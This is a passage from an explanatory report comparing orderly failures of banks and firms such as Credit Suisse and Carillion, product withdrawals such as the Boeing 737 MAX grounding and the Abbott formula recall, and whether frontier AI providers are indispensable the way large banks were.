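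Drexel's customers were fairly easy to protect because American brokers must keep customers' securities separate from their own. The brokerage moved the accounts to other firms and sold its own investments over the following weeks. But some financial firms refused to deliver securities before Drexel paid, and the New York Fed had to help trades settle.

The Bank of England organized a rescue of Barings in 1890 but let Barings fail in 1995. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, had hidden losses on Japanese shares, which Barings discovered on a Thursday. Over the weekend, other London banks were willing to put in capital, but Leeson's bets were still open and nobody knew how much more money those bets would lose. The Bank of England refused to cover an unlimited loss with public money, and Barings went into administration on Sunday night. The losses reached about £830 million, more than Barings'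 capital. ING bought the business for £1 about a week later and put in £660 million, so depositors got their money back.

Investors could see that both firms had caused their own problems, and had little reason to suspect that similar firms were hiding the same losses. Neither failure set off a run on other banks.

### Two banks sold overnight

Washington Mutual is still the largest bank to fail in American history. Depositors withdrew $16.7 billion in the ten days after Lehman's bankruptcy. On September 25, 2008, regulators closed the bank, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan for $1.9 billion the same evening. More than 2,200 branches opened as usual the next morning, and the deposit insurance fund paid nothing. JPMorgan could move this quickly partly because it had tried to buy the bank in March and was already familiar with its loans.

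The FDIC left Washington Mutual's bonds behind in the receivership, and bondholders took large losses. Wachovia's ten-year bonds fell from 73 cents on the dollar to 29 cents the next day, and its depositors withdrew $5.7 billion, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report. Officials agreed to help Citigroup buy Wachovia, but Wells Fargo then bought it without that help. Geithner later criticized the FDIC for imposing losses on bondholders during a panic. Wachovia had its own bad mortgages and might have needed a buyer anyway, but the timing suggests that the bondholders' losses hastened its collapse.

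Banco Popular failed when markets were calmer. It had lost money on Spanish property for years and was looking for a buyer when depositors began to run. On June 6, 2017, the European Central Bank declared it failing. Overnight the Single Resolution Board, the euro area's authority for failing banks, cancelled Popular's shares, used about €2 billion of its junior debt to absorb losses, and sold the bank to Santander for €1. Depositors and ordinary bondholders lost nothing. Santander supplied €13 billion in cash the next day and raised €7 billion in new capital.

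Later that month two banks in the Veneto region of Italy failed, and no buyer would take them on similar terms. The government paid Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank, about €4.8 billion to take over their good assets and offered up to €12 billion in guarantees. Junior creditors still took losses, but the lack of a willing buyer made the failures much more expensive for taxpayers.

### Carillion

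Carillion built roads and hospitals, and its staff cleaned hospitals, cooked school meals and maintained prisons. It held about 420 public contracts. In July 2017 it announced that contracts were worth £845 million less than it had reported. The government spent the next six months planning for a collapse. By January 2018 Carillion had £29 million in cash and debts of nearly £7 billion. Ministers refused its final request for support, and a court put it into liquidation.

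A liquidator normally stops a firm's work to save money. At Carillion the Official Receiver, a civil servant who handles insolvencies, kept the staff working while he looked for other contractors to take over. The government made £150 million available because Carillion did not have enough cash to pay wages. About three-quarters of its British employees moved to new employers, and most public services continued without interruption. The National Audit Office estimated the net cost to taxpayers at £148 million.

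Other people lost far more. Carillion owed some 30,000 suppliers about £2 billion, most of which they never received, and many members of its pension schemes lost part of their benefits. Work also stopped on two half-built hospitals, in Liverpool and near Birmingham, which opened in 2022 and 2024, roughly five and six years late. The hospitals were harder to hand over than a team of cleaners, which a new employer could take on in weeks, because the new builders first had to find and repair Carillion's mistakes.

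### The laws written after 2008

After Lehman's bankruptcy, governments tried to make orderly failure possible for the largest financial firms. In 2011 the G20 countries endorsed the *Key Attributes*, an international standard for resolution written by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries.

The rules require large banks to write living wills, which are plans for closing or breaking up the bank without stopping its vital functions. Writing the plan can reveal, for example, that one subsidiary runs the computers for all the others. In 2016 regulators jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks as not credible, and the banks had to fix them.

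The largest banks must also issue enough long-term debt to cover a severe loss. Under the international standard, a bank's equity and loss-absorbing debt together must equal at least 18% of its assets, after an adjustment for risk. The parent company usually issues this debt and lends the money to its banking subsidiary. Suppose the subsidiary has:

- assets of 100
- deposits of 82
- a loan of 10 from its parent
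- equity of 8, which the parent owns

If the subsidiary loses 12, it owns 88 but owes 92. The parent cancels its loan, which leaves the subsidiary with equity of 6. The authority then wipes out the parent's shareholders and gives its bondholders the shares, worth 6, instead of their bonds, worth 10. The subsidiary stays open and its depositors need not do anything. Regulators call this a "single point of entry", because only the parent goes through resolution.

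In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act lets the FDIC take over a large financial firm that is not a bank, such as Lehman or AIG. A takeover usually needs the same approvals as an exception to the FDIC's least-cost rule. If the firm objects, a court has 24 hours to decide. For about one business day, the law also stops derivatives counterparties from ending their contracts, so that the FDIC can move the contracts to a new company. This pause addresses the kind of rush to seize collateral that officials feared at LTCM.

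The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to keep the firm running, and other large financial firms must cover any loss. At first it may borrow only up to 10% of the firm's assets, although the limit can rise once the FDIC has valued them. At Lehman the initial limit would have been about $60 billion, less than the $88 billion Ball estimated the firm needed. No government has used this power, and it covers only financial companies, not carmakers or software firms.

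### Credit Suisse's unused plan

Credit Suisse was the first bank on the international list of the most important banks to come close to resolution. It had about 50,000 employees and more than 1,100 companies. The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) blamed the crisis on years of mismanagement by executives who defied repeated warnings from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator.

In October 2022 rumors led Credit Suisse's customers to withdraw up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day. The bank survived because it held 230 billion francs in cash and easily sold assets. A second run began in March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when Credit Suisse's largest shareholder ruled out investing more. On March 15 the bank asked the Swiss central bank for 50 billion francs, and by Sunday, March 19, it could not continue without a rescue or resolution.

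FINMA had spent months preparing a bail-in with regulators in other countries, and the orders were ready to sign that Sunday. According to the FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), the bail-in would have wiped out the shareholders and turned all the loss-absorbing bonds into shares. It would have increased the bank's capital by about 73 billion francs. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with equity of about 44% of its risk-adjusted assets, several times what the rules required.

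Swiss officials instead arranged for UBS, the country's other giant bank, to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs in UBS shares. The government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS covered the first 5 billion. The central bank offered up to 200 billion francs of new loans, half of them guaranteed by the government. An emergency decree removed the right of shareholders at both banks to vote on the merger. The need for a shareholder vote had helped to stop Barclays from buying Lehman. Credit Suisse repaid the guaranteed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August without using it.

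FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* explains why officials preferred the merger. They expected a strong buyer to restore confidence immediately, whereas customers might have kept leaving a bank that the state had just restructured. Nobody had tried a bail-in on this scale, and investors were already nervous. Officials also wanted to keep the bail-in bonds available to absorb losses if the merger failed, because the only option left after a failed bail-in was bankruptcy.

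The worry about customers was reasonable. Credit Suisse had met its capital requirements throughout the run and customers left anyway, so more capital might not have brought them back. A bail-in also does not raise cash, so the bank would still have needed a public loan of up to 100 billion francs. Swiss law did not yet provide for such a loan, so the government would have had to use emergency powers for the bail-in too.

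The evidence that a bail-in would have set off a wider crisis is weaker. The FSB interviewed 13 large investors, most of whom had expected a bail-in and thought Credit Suisse's problems were specific to that bank. It also cites the Swiss government's Expert Group on Banking Stability, which found that most of the foreign authorities and private institutions it interviewed thought the risk of a wider crisis was much smaller than Swiss officials did. But these people were interviewed after the crisis had passed, and they would not have been held responsible for a mistake.

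The bail-in also carried a legal risk because many of the bondholders were American. US law treats turning bonds into shares as a sale of securities, which must be registered unless an exemption applies. Staff at the US securities regulator thought a bank would struggle to prepare the necessary disclosures over a weekend. FINMA had found a way to comply but expected some legal problems to remain after the bail-in.

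The FSB concluded that its framework was sound, because it had given the Swiss "an executable alternative". The FSB wrote the framework, so it had an interest in that conclusion. BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) reports that Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister, thought a bank like Credit Suisse "cannot simply be wound up". Yet FINMA had given the bank full marks for its resolution planning only months earlier, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023).

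FINMA says it would have ordered the bail-in if the merger talks had failed. But officials were also considering temporary public ownership and a forced merger, and the parliamentary committee found it unclear which of the three they would have chosen.

### The bondholders go to court

Credit Suisse's shareholders received 3 billion francs in the merger, while holders of its additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds received nothing. Banks issue AT1 bonds to absorb losses early in a crisis, but in a liquidation their holders rank ahead of shareholders. If the 3 billion had gone to the AT1 holders instead, they would have recovered about 19% of the 16 billion they were owed.

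FINMA ordered the write-off because the terms of Credit Suisse's bonds allowed one if the bank received extraordinary state support. Martino, Perotti and Vos (2026) credit the write-off with preventing a messy default and making the merger easier. But in October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the write-off had no legal basis (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). Credit Suisse had run short of cash but still met its capital requirements, so the event that would have allowed a write-off had not happened. The court also found part of the emergency decree unconstitutional (JURIST, *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful*, 2025).

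FINMA appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, which had not decided the case by late October 2026. Other rulings that year favored the government. In July a US appeals court rejected a suit by AT1 holders because Switzerland had acted as a regulator, not as a private business (Corriere del Ticino, *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione*, 2026). The Federal Supreme Court also upheld the use of emergency powers in a separate claim against the state, according to Feller and Frey's *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (2026).

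In October the Supreme Court approved the government's cancellation of Credit Suisse bonuses, overturning the lower court that had also ruled for the AT1 holders. The judges thought the lower court had read the law too narrowly, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). That may help FINMA, but the AT1 case also depends on what the bond contracts allowed. Switzerland faces at least nine further complaints under investment treaties, according to IISD's *Switzerland faces ISDS claims over Credit Suisse AT1 bond write-off* (2026). Officials had avoided a bail-in partly because of its legal risks, but they have now been in court over the merger for more than three years.

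### Swiss reform

In April 2024 the Swiss government proposed 22 measures, including better access to cash in a crisis and stronger resolution planning. The biggest dispute has been over how much equity UBS must hold against its foreign subsidiaries. Suppose a subsidiary is valued at 10 billion francs on the parent bank's books and becomes worthless. If the parent had to hold only 5 billion of equity against it, the other 5 billion of the loss would use up equity meant to protect the rest of the bank. Requiring 9 billion would reduce that shortfall to 1 billion.

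The government wanted UBS to back these holdings fully with equity. In September 2026 the upper house of parliament voted 29 to 16 for 90% instead (trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026)). UBS estimated this would add about $16 billion to its capital requirement (EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries* (2026)). A committee of the lower house narrowly backed the same figure in November (Bilanz's *Nationalratskommission bestätigt dickeren UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026)).

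More equity would make UBS less likely to fail and let it sell foreign businesses in a crisis without draining the parent's capital. But it would not help officials find a buyer for the whole bank, because the merger left Switzerland with one giant bank and no other Swiss bank large enough to take it over.

### What made orderly failure possible

A ready buyer made the biggest difference for the banks. JPMorgan and Santander had both studied their targets beforehand, whereas in 1984 nobody could examine Continental's loans in time. But each sale makes the buyer larger and leaves fewer possible buyers for the next failure. Carillion's collapse shows that a government can manage without a single buyer if it can appoint someone to run the firm while it divides up the work.

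But a firm can fail in an orderly way only if its work can be divided. Drexel's customer accounts were already separate, and Carillion's cleaning contracts could go to different companies. Credit Suisse had moved its Swiss deposits and payments into a subsidiary with its own license, which FINMA planned to keep open if the rest of the group went bankrupt. FINMA still expected such a bankruptcy to damage the Swiss economy considerably, so separating the vital functions would only have limited the harm.

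Someone also has to pay for the firm's operations in the meantime. Carillion's liquidator needed £150 million, a small fraction of its debts, while a restructured Credit Suisse might have needed 100 billion francs in loans. The parliamentary committee thought that if Swiss law had provided for such loans, officials could have restored confidence in the autumn of 2022 without emergency powers.

Finally, an orderly failure is easier when other firms are healthy. Washington Mutual's customers hardly noticed its failure, but its bondholders' losses frightened Wachovia's creditors because the whole industry was in trouble. Banco Popular failed in a calm month, and officials imposed losses on its investors overnight. Credit Suisse failed nine days after Silicon Valley Bank, and officials chose not to use the bail-in they had ready to sign.

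## Can a dangerous product be withdrawn while its maker survives?

A new owner could keep Washington Mutual's branches open, but a sale does not fix a plane that crashes or baby formula with bacteria in it. Officials have to stop the dangerous product or conduct, and the company may be healthy enough to survive. The table compares six cases.

| Case | Hazard | Who could stop it | What depended on it | How long it stayed off |
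|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Software that could force the nose down | Aviation regulators | 59 airlines | 20 months in the US |
| Abbott's Michigan plant | Bacteria in infant formula | Abbott, the US food regulator, a court | About 16% of US formula | Over three months, and again after a flood |
| Japan's nuclear reactors | Meltdown after an earthquake or tsunami | Regulator, local governors, courts | About a quarter of Japan's electricity | From about a year to almost 14 years; many remain off |
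| Takata airbags | Inflators that could explode | Regulators, carmakers | Tens of millions of drivers | Most stayed in use until replacements arrived |
| Arthur Andersen | Destroyed evidence about a client | Prosecutors, securities regulator | About 2,300 public companies | Permanently |
| HSBC | Money laundering | Prosecutors, bank regulators | Depositors and borrowers worldwide | The bank never closed |

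### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing dangerously high. MCAS relied on a single sensor. If that sensor was wrong, the software could push the nose down again each time the pilots corrected it. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had approved the plane, ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure but let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

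In December FAA staff estimated that, without new software, a fleet of 4,800 planes would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. If the risk was the same for every plane in every year, 350 planes had about a 2% chance of a crash in those seven months, which may have seemed tolerable. But the estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would react correctly. One of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds to respond, and called the result "catastrophic". If only 90 out of 100 pilots had reacted correctly, the chance of a crash would have been about 20%.

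Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the planes before an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. Within two days, regulators in China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the plane. On the evening of March 12, the FAA still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Some of its engineers disagreed because the two crashes looked alike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*, but senior officials wanted more data. The next day, those officials saw from satellite data that the flight resembled Lion Air's, and learned from a part in the wreckage that MCAS could have been active. They grounded the plane that afternoon.

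The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA normally waited for detailed data, but called its procedures outdated (CNN, 2023). The House committee's Democratic staff thought the FAA had become too close to Boeing. The FAA also had more to lose from a grounding than foreign regulators did, because a grounding would cast doubt on its own approval of the plane. But since waiting for data was normal, the delay alone does not prove favoritism.

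At the time, 59 airlines had 387 of the planes, only 74 of them in the United States. Airlines canceled flights and kept older planes in service. Boeing bore much of the cost. By January 2020, when it stopped building the plane, it had recorded $18.6 billion in charges, according to FreightWaves' *MAX grounding pushes Boeing to $1 billion fourth-quarter loss*. In the last quarter of 2019 alone, it added $2.6 billion for concessions to customers (Boeing, 2020). But the company had other products, and delivered 45 of its larger 787s in the same quarter. When the pandemic stopped most air travel, Boeing borrowed $25 billion from bond investors and did not take a government loan. The Federal Reserve had made that borrowing easier by promising to buy corporate bonds.

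The FAA lifted the grounding of the 737 MAX on November 18, 2020, after its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. The new software uses both of the plane's sensors, pushes the nose down only once each time the sensors show the nose pointing too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to pull it back up (FAA, 2020). Airlines still had to install the changes and retrain their pilots before flying passengers on the plane, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022).

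The FAA acted much faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the next day the FAA grounded 171 planes, which stayed on the ground for about three weeks. It also limited Boeing's 737 MAX production to 38 planes a month until October 2025. The cause was easier to see this time, and a short inspection could show whether a plane was safe.

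### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility, and the department agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company paid penalties and improved its fraud-prevention program. In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had not improved the program enough, so the company again faced prosecution.

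Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of an independent monitor. The next deal did not require a guilty plea or a monitor. Under the terms in the Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Consent Motion* (2025), Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion more, including $455 million (about 40%) for its own safety and compliance programs. It also had to hire a compliance consultant of its choice.

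O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) explains that a judge may not overrule prosecutors who act in good faith just because he disagrees with them. Some of the victims' families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit rejected their petitions in March (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). The court refused to rehear the case in May, and its ruling took effect in June, according to the Department of Justice's case timeline, *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

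Prosecutors said they wanted to avoid the risk of losing at trial. O'Connor called this reason "unserious", because Boeing had signed a confession. Prosecutors also pointed to the FAA's closer supervision of Boeing's factories, and said the families of more than 110 victims supported a settlement or did not oppose it. A conviction could have endangered Boeing's government contracts, which may have made a settlement more attractive. But the Justice Department had been ready to accept a guilty plea in 2024, so Boeing's importance is at most part of the explanation.

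### Abbott's formula plant

In February 2022 inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found *Cronobacter* bacteria in Abbott's plant in Sturgis, Michigan, which made powdered infant formula. The bacteria can cause deadly sepsis or meningitis in babies. Four infants who had drunk formula from the plant had fallen ill, and two had died. On February 17 the FDA warned parents not to use some of Abbott's products, and Abbott recalled them and stopped production.

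The FDA could have acted sooner. An FDA employee accidentally archived a whistleblower's email about the plant in early 2021. After a separate complaint that October, the agency took 102 days to inspect the plant, according to a government audit reported by CBS News.

Abbott had about 40% of the American market for powdered infant formula, according to Food Safety News' *Infant formula producer says it will reopen manufacturing facility*. Its Sturgis plant made about 40% of Abbott's US formula, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *FDA's Failures in the Infant Formula Debacle Cry Out for Reform*. The plant therefore supplied roughly 16% of the country's formula (0.4 × 0.4).

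The shortage was worse than that figure suggests. Tariffs and strict rules kept imports very low, other factories could not expand quickly, and worried parents bought extra cans. About half of the country's formula went to families in a federal nutrition program in which each state contracted with a single manufacturer. In states that had contracted with Abbott, families needed a waiver to buy another brand. By early May, stores had run out of 43% of formula products, according to one count.

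On May 16 Abbott accepted a consent decree, a court-supervised agreement that let it reopen the plant once it met the FDA's safety conditions. The Department of Justice (2022) had accused the company and three of its managers of breaking safety rules. Abbott (2022) expected to restart within two weeks of FDA approval, but said new formula would take another six to eight weeks to reach stores. The plant reopened on June 4, flooded in a storm less than two weeks later, and did not resume making Abbott's main brand until late August.

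Officials made imports easier and used military planes to bring in formula. But the FDA announced its new import rules only on the day of the consent decree, three months after the plant closed. If it had changed them in February, much of that formula could have arrived before the shelves emptied.

Some babies with rare disorders could not safely switch to other formulas. The FDA let Abbott release some of the specialty formula it had held back, case by case, because going without it was riskier for these babies. Abbott argued that federal investigators had found no link between its formula and the illnesses. But the investigators could compare bacteria from only two of the four infants with samples from the plant, so the lack of a match did not show that the formula was safe.

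### TEPCO and Japan's reactors

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), supplied electricity to the Tokyo region. Nobody knew how many of Japan's 54 reactors had similar weaknesses.

Japan's reactors went offline one at a time. Prime Minister Naoto Kan had no legal power to close the Hamaoka plant, which stands in an area where experts expected a major earthquake, so he asked its owner to shut it down, and the owner agreed. Other reactors stopped for routine inspections, which the law required about every 13 months, and local leaders would not approve their restart. The last reactor went offline in May 2012, so power companies had 14 months to restart old gas and oil plants and find fuel for them. In the summer of 2011 the government also made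 large electricity users around Tokyo cut their peak demand by 15%.

Japan avoided long blackouts, but imported fuel made electricity more expensive. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people therefore heated their homes less, which caused at least 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in the cities they studied. This shows that withdrawing a dangerous product can also kill people, in ways that are harder to see. The shutdown may still have been the right decision, because nobody knows whether it prevented another accident.

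TEPCO could not pay for the damage it had caused. In an ordinary bankruptcy, its bondholders would have ranked ahead of people who had lost their homes, because Japanese law gave utility bonds priority. The government instead kept the company in business and provided public money for compensation. In July 2012 it invested 1 trillion yen in TEPCO and took just over half of the voting rights. Lenders continued to receive payment, and existing shareholders kept a smaller stake.

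The government also created a new nuclear regulator in 2012. The old one had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2021 the new regulator barred TEPCO from operating its large Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, and kept the ban in place for more than two years. TEPCO had estimated that restarting a reactor there would improve its finances by about 100 billion yen a year, so the ban was expensive for the state, TEPCO's majority owner.

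TEPCO restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in January 2026, almost 14 years after it shut down. It was the company's first restart since the disaster. By then, power companies across Japan had restarted 15 of the 33 reactors that could still run.

### Takata's airbags

An airbag inflator burns a chemical to produce gas. Takata, a Japanese company, used ammonium nitrate, which can break down after years of heat and humidity and then burn too fast. The inflator may explode in a crash and throw pieces of metal at the driver. These explosions have killed at least 28 people in the United States. Carmakers there eventually recalled about 67 million of the inflators.

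Carmakers could not replace all of Takata's airbag inflators at once. Takata's competitors needed time to build production lines and adapt their inflators to each car model. Some of the early replacements were new Takata inflators with the same chemical, so carmakers later had to replace those too. In 2015 the US road safety regulator took charge of the schedule and gave priority to older cars in hot, humid places. Owners of other cars had to wait, some for years.

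Switching off the airbags in the meantime would make drivers safer only if the inflators exploded often. Suppose airbags inflate in 10,000 crashes and save 200 lives. If 1% of the inflators explode and one explosion in ten is fatal, the defect kills 10 people, so drivers are much safer with the airbags on. If half of the inflators explode, the defect kills 500, and the airbags should be off. The regulator made a similar distinction in 2016. It told the owners of some Hondas and Acuras from 2001 to 2003 to drive only to a dealer for repair, because tests had shown that their inflators had as much as a 50% chance of exploding in a crash. It let most other owners keep driving.

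Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017 for hiding test results, and filed for bankruptcy that June. A competitor, Key Safety Systems, bought most of its businesses other than inflators for about $1.6 billion. Carmakers helped keep Takata's inflator production going during the bankruptcy because they still needed its parts to replace the dangerous ones.

### Arthur Andersen and HSBC

Prosecutors can also put a firm out of business without meaning to. Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms, with about 28,000 employees in the United States. Its staff had shredded documents about Enron, an energy company it had audited, which collapsed in 2001. The Justice Department charged the whole firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. Federal rules barred convicted firms from auditing public companies, so Andersen gave up that work by the end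 of August.

Andersen's clients moved to other auditors within months, often along with the employees who had worked on their accounts. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then almost nothing of the firm remained. The charge was only one cause of the collapse. Clients had already started leaving because of Enron, and an audit is of little use to a company if investors don't trust the auditor.

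Andersen's collapse left only four large accounting firms, which made it harder to punish the next one. When prosecutors investigated KPMG, one of the four, over illegal tax shelters in 2005, they settled for $456 million and a promise of reform. They worried about what a conviction would do to KPMG's employees and to the companies it audited.

Officials had a similar worry about HSBC, a British bank that had broken US sanctions and through which Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million. A money laundering conviction would have forced regulators to consider closing its American bank. George Osborne, the British finance minister, warned American officials that prosecution could destabilize the financial system. In December 2012 the Justice Department postponed prosecution, and HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion and accept an outside monitor for five years. A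 congressional staff report later found that the department's own money laundering specialists had wanted to prosecute.

The fear was probably exaggerated. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff searched for public companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none. In 2024 TD Bank, one of the ten largest banks in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. It paid about $3 billion and kept its license, though regulators limited how large its US business could grow. HSBC was bigger and operated in more countries, and officials in 2012 did not have the TD Bank case as a precedent. But they could have asked bank regulators whether HSBC would keep its license after a guilty plea.

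Stopping the laundering also didn't require a conviction. HSBC had left the bulk banknote business in 2010, and it could close suspicious accounts while still serving its other customers.

### Why some products were easier to stop

The damage from withdrawing a product depended less on its market share than on how quickly customers could get a substitute. Japan's reactors supplied a larger share of its electricity than Sturgis did of American formula, but Japan had idle power plants and more than a year to bring them back. The formula industry had little spare capacity and no warning. Andersen's clients could hire one of four other large firms. Most replacements for Takata's inflators had not been made yet. The inflators were also installed in millions of separate cars, so no government could switch them off centrally, as a government did with a leading AI model in 2026.

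The maker's survival depended mainly on whether it could separate the dangerous product from the rest of its business. Boeing still had other planes to sell, and Abbott sold medical devices and medicines. Andersen's clients were all paying for the same reputation, so a criminal charge against the firm damaged its whole business. TEPCO could keep delivering electricity without its reactors, but it needed public money to pay for the disaster.

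Officials acted fastest when they could see both the harm and its cause. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 only after a second crash, but in 2024 it grounded the MAX 9 within a day of a panel blowing out in flight. GM cars with a faulty ignition switch stayed on the road for more than a decade, partly because the deaths looked like ordinary accidents.

Someone also needs the power to order a stop and the independence to use it. Kan could only ask Hamaoka's owner to shut the plant down, and it would have kept running if the owner had refused. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX at any time, but that meant questioning its own approval of the plane. The foreign regulators who grounded it first had played a smaller part in that approval.

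## Are AI providers indispensable in the way banks were?

An economy can depend on an AI company in two ways. Customers may need its models to do their work, and suppliers, lenders and shareholders may need it to keep spending. If only the spending matters, a government can let the company close and support the economy by other means, such as a tax cut. If customers cannot work without the service, somebody has to keep it running or provide a substitute.

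### Could customers switch to another provider?

Most American businesses still do not use AI, and many of those that do could manage without it for a few days. Software companies would struggle more, because their programmers now hand much of their work to AI. Some customers also depend on a frontier provider without knowing it. For example, a hospital may buy a scheduling program from a small firm that runs it on a frontier provider's model.

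The US government uses several AI providers. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A month later OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for about $1, which suggests they expected agencies to remain customers.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said in November 2025 that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that "if one fails, others will take its place", as Quartz reported. The availability of substitutes is the main reason to think that no single provider is indispensable. A program that uses an AI model sends it text over the internet and gets text back, so a programmer can often switch the program to a competitor's model within hours.

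Checking that the new model does the job equally well takes longer. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, and a bank or hospital has to approve a new supplier before giving it confidential data. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that only 11% of the companies it surveyed had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same one. Those companies were free to stay, so the survey does not show how fast they could leave in an emergency.

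The competitors would also need enough spare computing capacity. Suppose five providers each serve 20% of all demand and use 85% of their capacity. If one stops, the other four can take on only about 70% of its work. If the provider that stops had served 40% of demand, the others could take on only about a quarter of its work.

Bankruptcy alone need not cause this shortage. The failed company's data centers would still exist, and a court could let it keep operating while a buyer took over. Its customers would also have less reason to run than a bank's depositors, since they would lose a service but not their savings.

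### Spending, debt and circular deals

By November 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had signed agreements worth $1.1 trillion with chipmakers and cloud companies, which rent out computing power. That was more than twice its $500 billion valuation at the time. Most of this was promised future purchases rather than debt, and suppliers would lose those orders if OpenAI failed. Leicht points out in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that much of the industry's planned spending is on data centers and chips that have not yet been built or shipped.

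The AI industry increasingly relies on borrowed money. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, puts this year's investment in AI at nearly $1 trillion. He writes that the largest technology companies used to pay for data centers out of their profits but now borrow as well. Smaller companies borrow against their chips, their buildings and the rent they expect to collect. Banks, insurers and pension funds provide some of the money, often through special-purpose vehicles, separate companies that borrow in their own name. This makes it hard to see who would bear a loss.

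Some of the deals are circular. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the AI company then fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and a large customer at the same time. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, both supplies AI companies and invests in them.

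Losses could also reach lenders through a fall in the price of chips. Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser, told Axios, in *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*, that chips serve as collateral for billions of dollars of loans. A lender that has lent $70 million against chips worth $100 million is covered unless their price falls by more than 30%. But a failure at OpenAI could make other companies stop buying chips, and a 40% fall would leave this lender $10 million short. Fire sales spread losses between banks in the same way.

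### The fall in AI shares

Investors saw these links partly tested in the autumn of 2026. AI shares were already falling sharply on November 5, according to the Associated Press's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). A few days later, a leadership crisis began at Nvidia, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left. By Schiff's count, the AI sector lost $500 billion in the first six days.

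By November 20 Nvidia's shares had fallen 47.5% from their peak on October 6, wiping out more than $2.5 trillion in market value. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index was down 17.9% and the broader S&P 500 was down 11.6%. The leadership crisis explains only part of the fall. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) lists several other causes, including tighter credit, doubts that AI spending could last, and midterm election votes for moratoriums on data centers.

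Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23, and its shares rose 31.5% that day. They were still about 31% below their peak, and they fell again the next morning, as did shares of CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips (the Associated Press' *Wall Street's sugar high quickly disappears* (2026)). AI shares had recovered some ground by December 1, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

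Shares fell again on December 4, partly because of a report that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the quarter. Shares in Oracle, a cloud company that is building data centers for OpenAI, hit their lowest level in more than three years, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Investors evidently think trouble at OpenAI would hurt its suppliers.

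These losses were far larger than those of Lehman's creditors, but they fell on shareholders, who cannot demand their money back from the company. Nvidia lost almost half its value while reporting runaway demand for its chips and raising its revenue forecast for 2027. A fall in share prices can hurt the whole economy without interrupting the service customers use.

### Are AI companies like banks?

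The Basel Committee's five factors for judging a bank's importance give a mixed result for the largest AI companies.

| Factor | Points toward indispensable | Points away |
|---|---|---|
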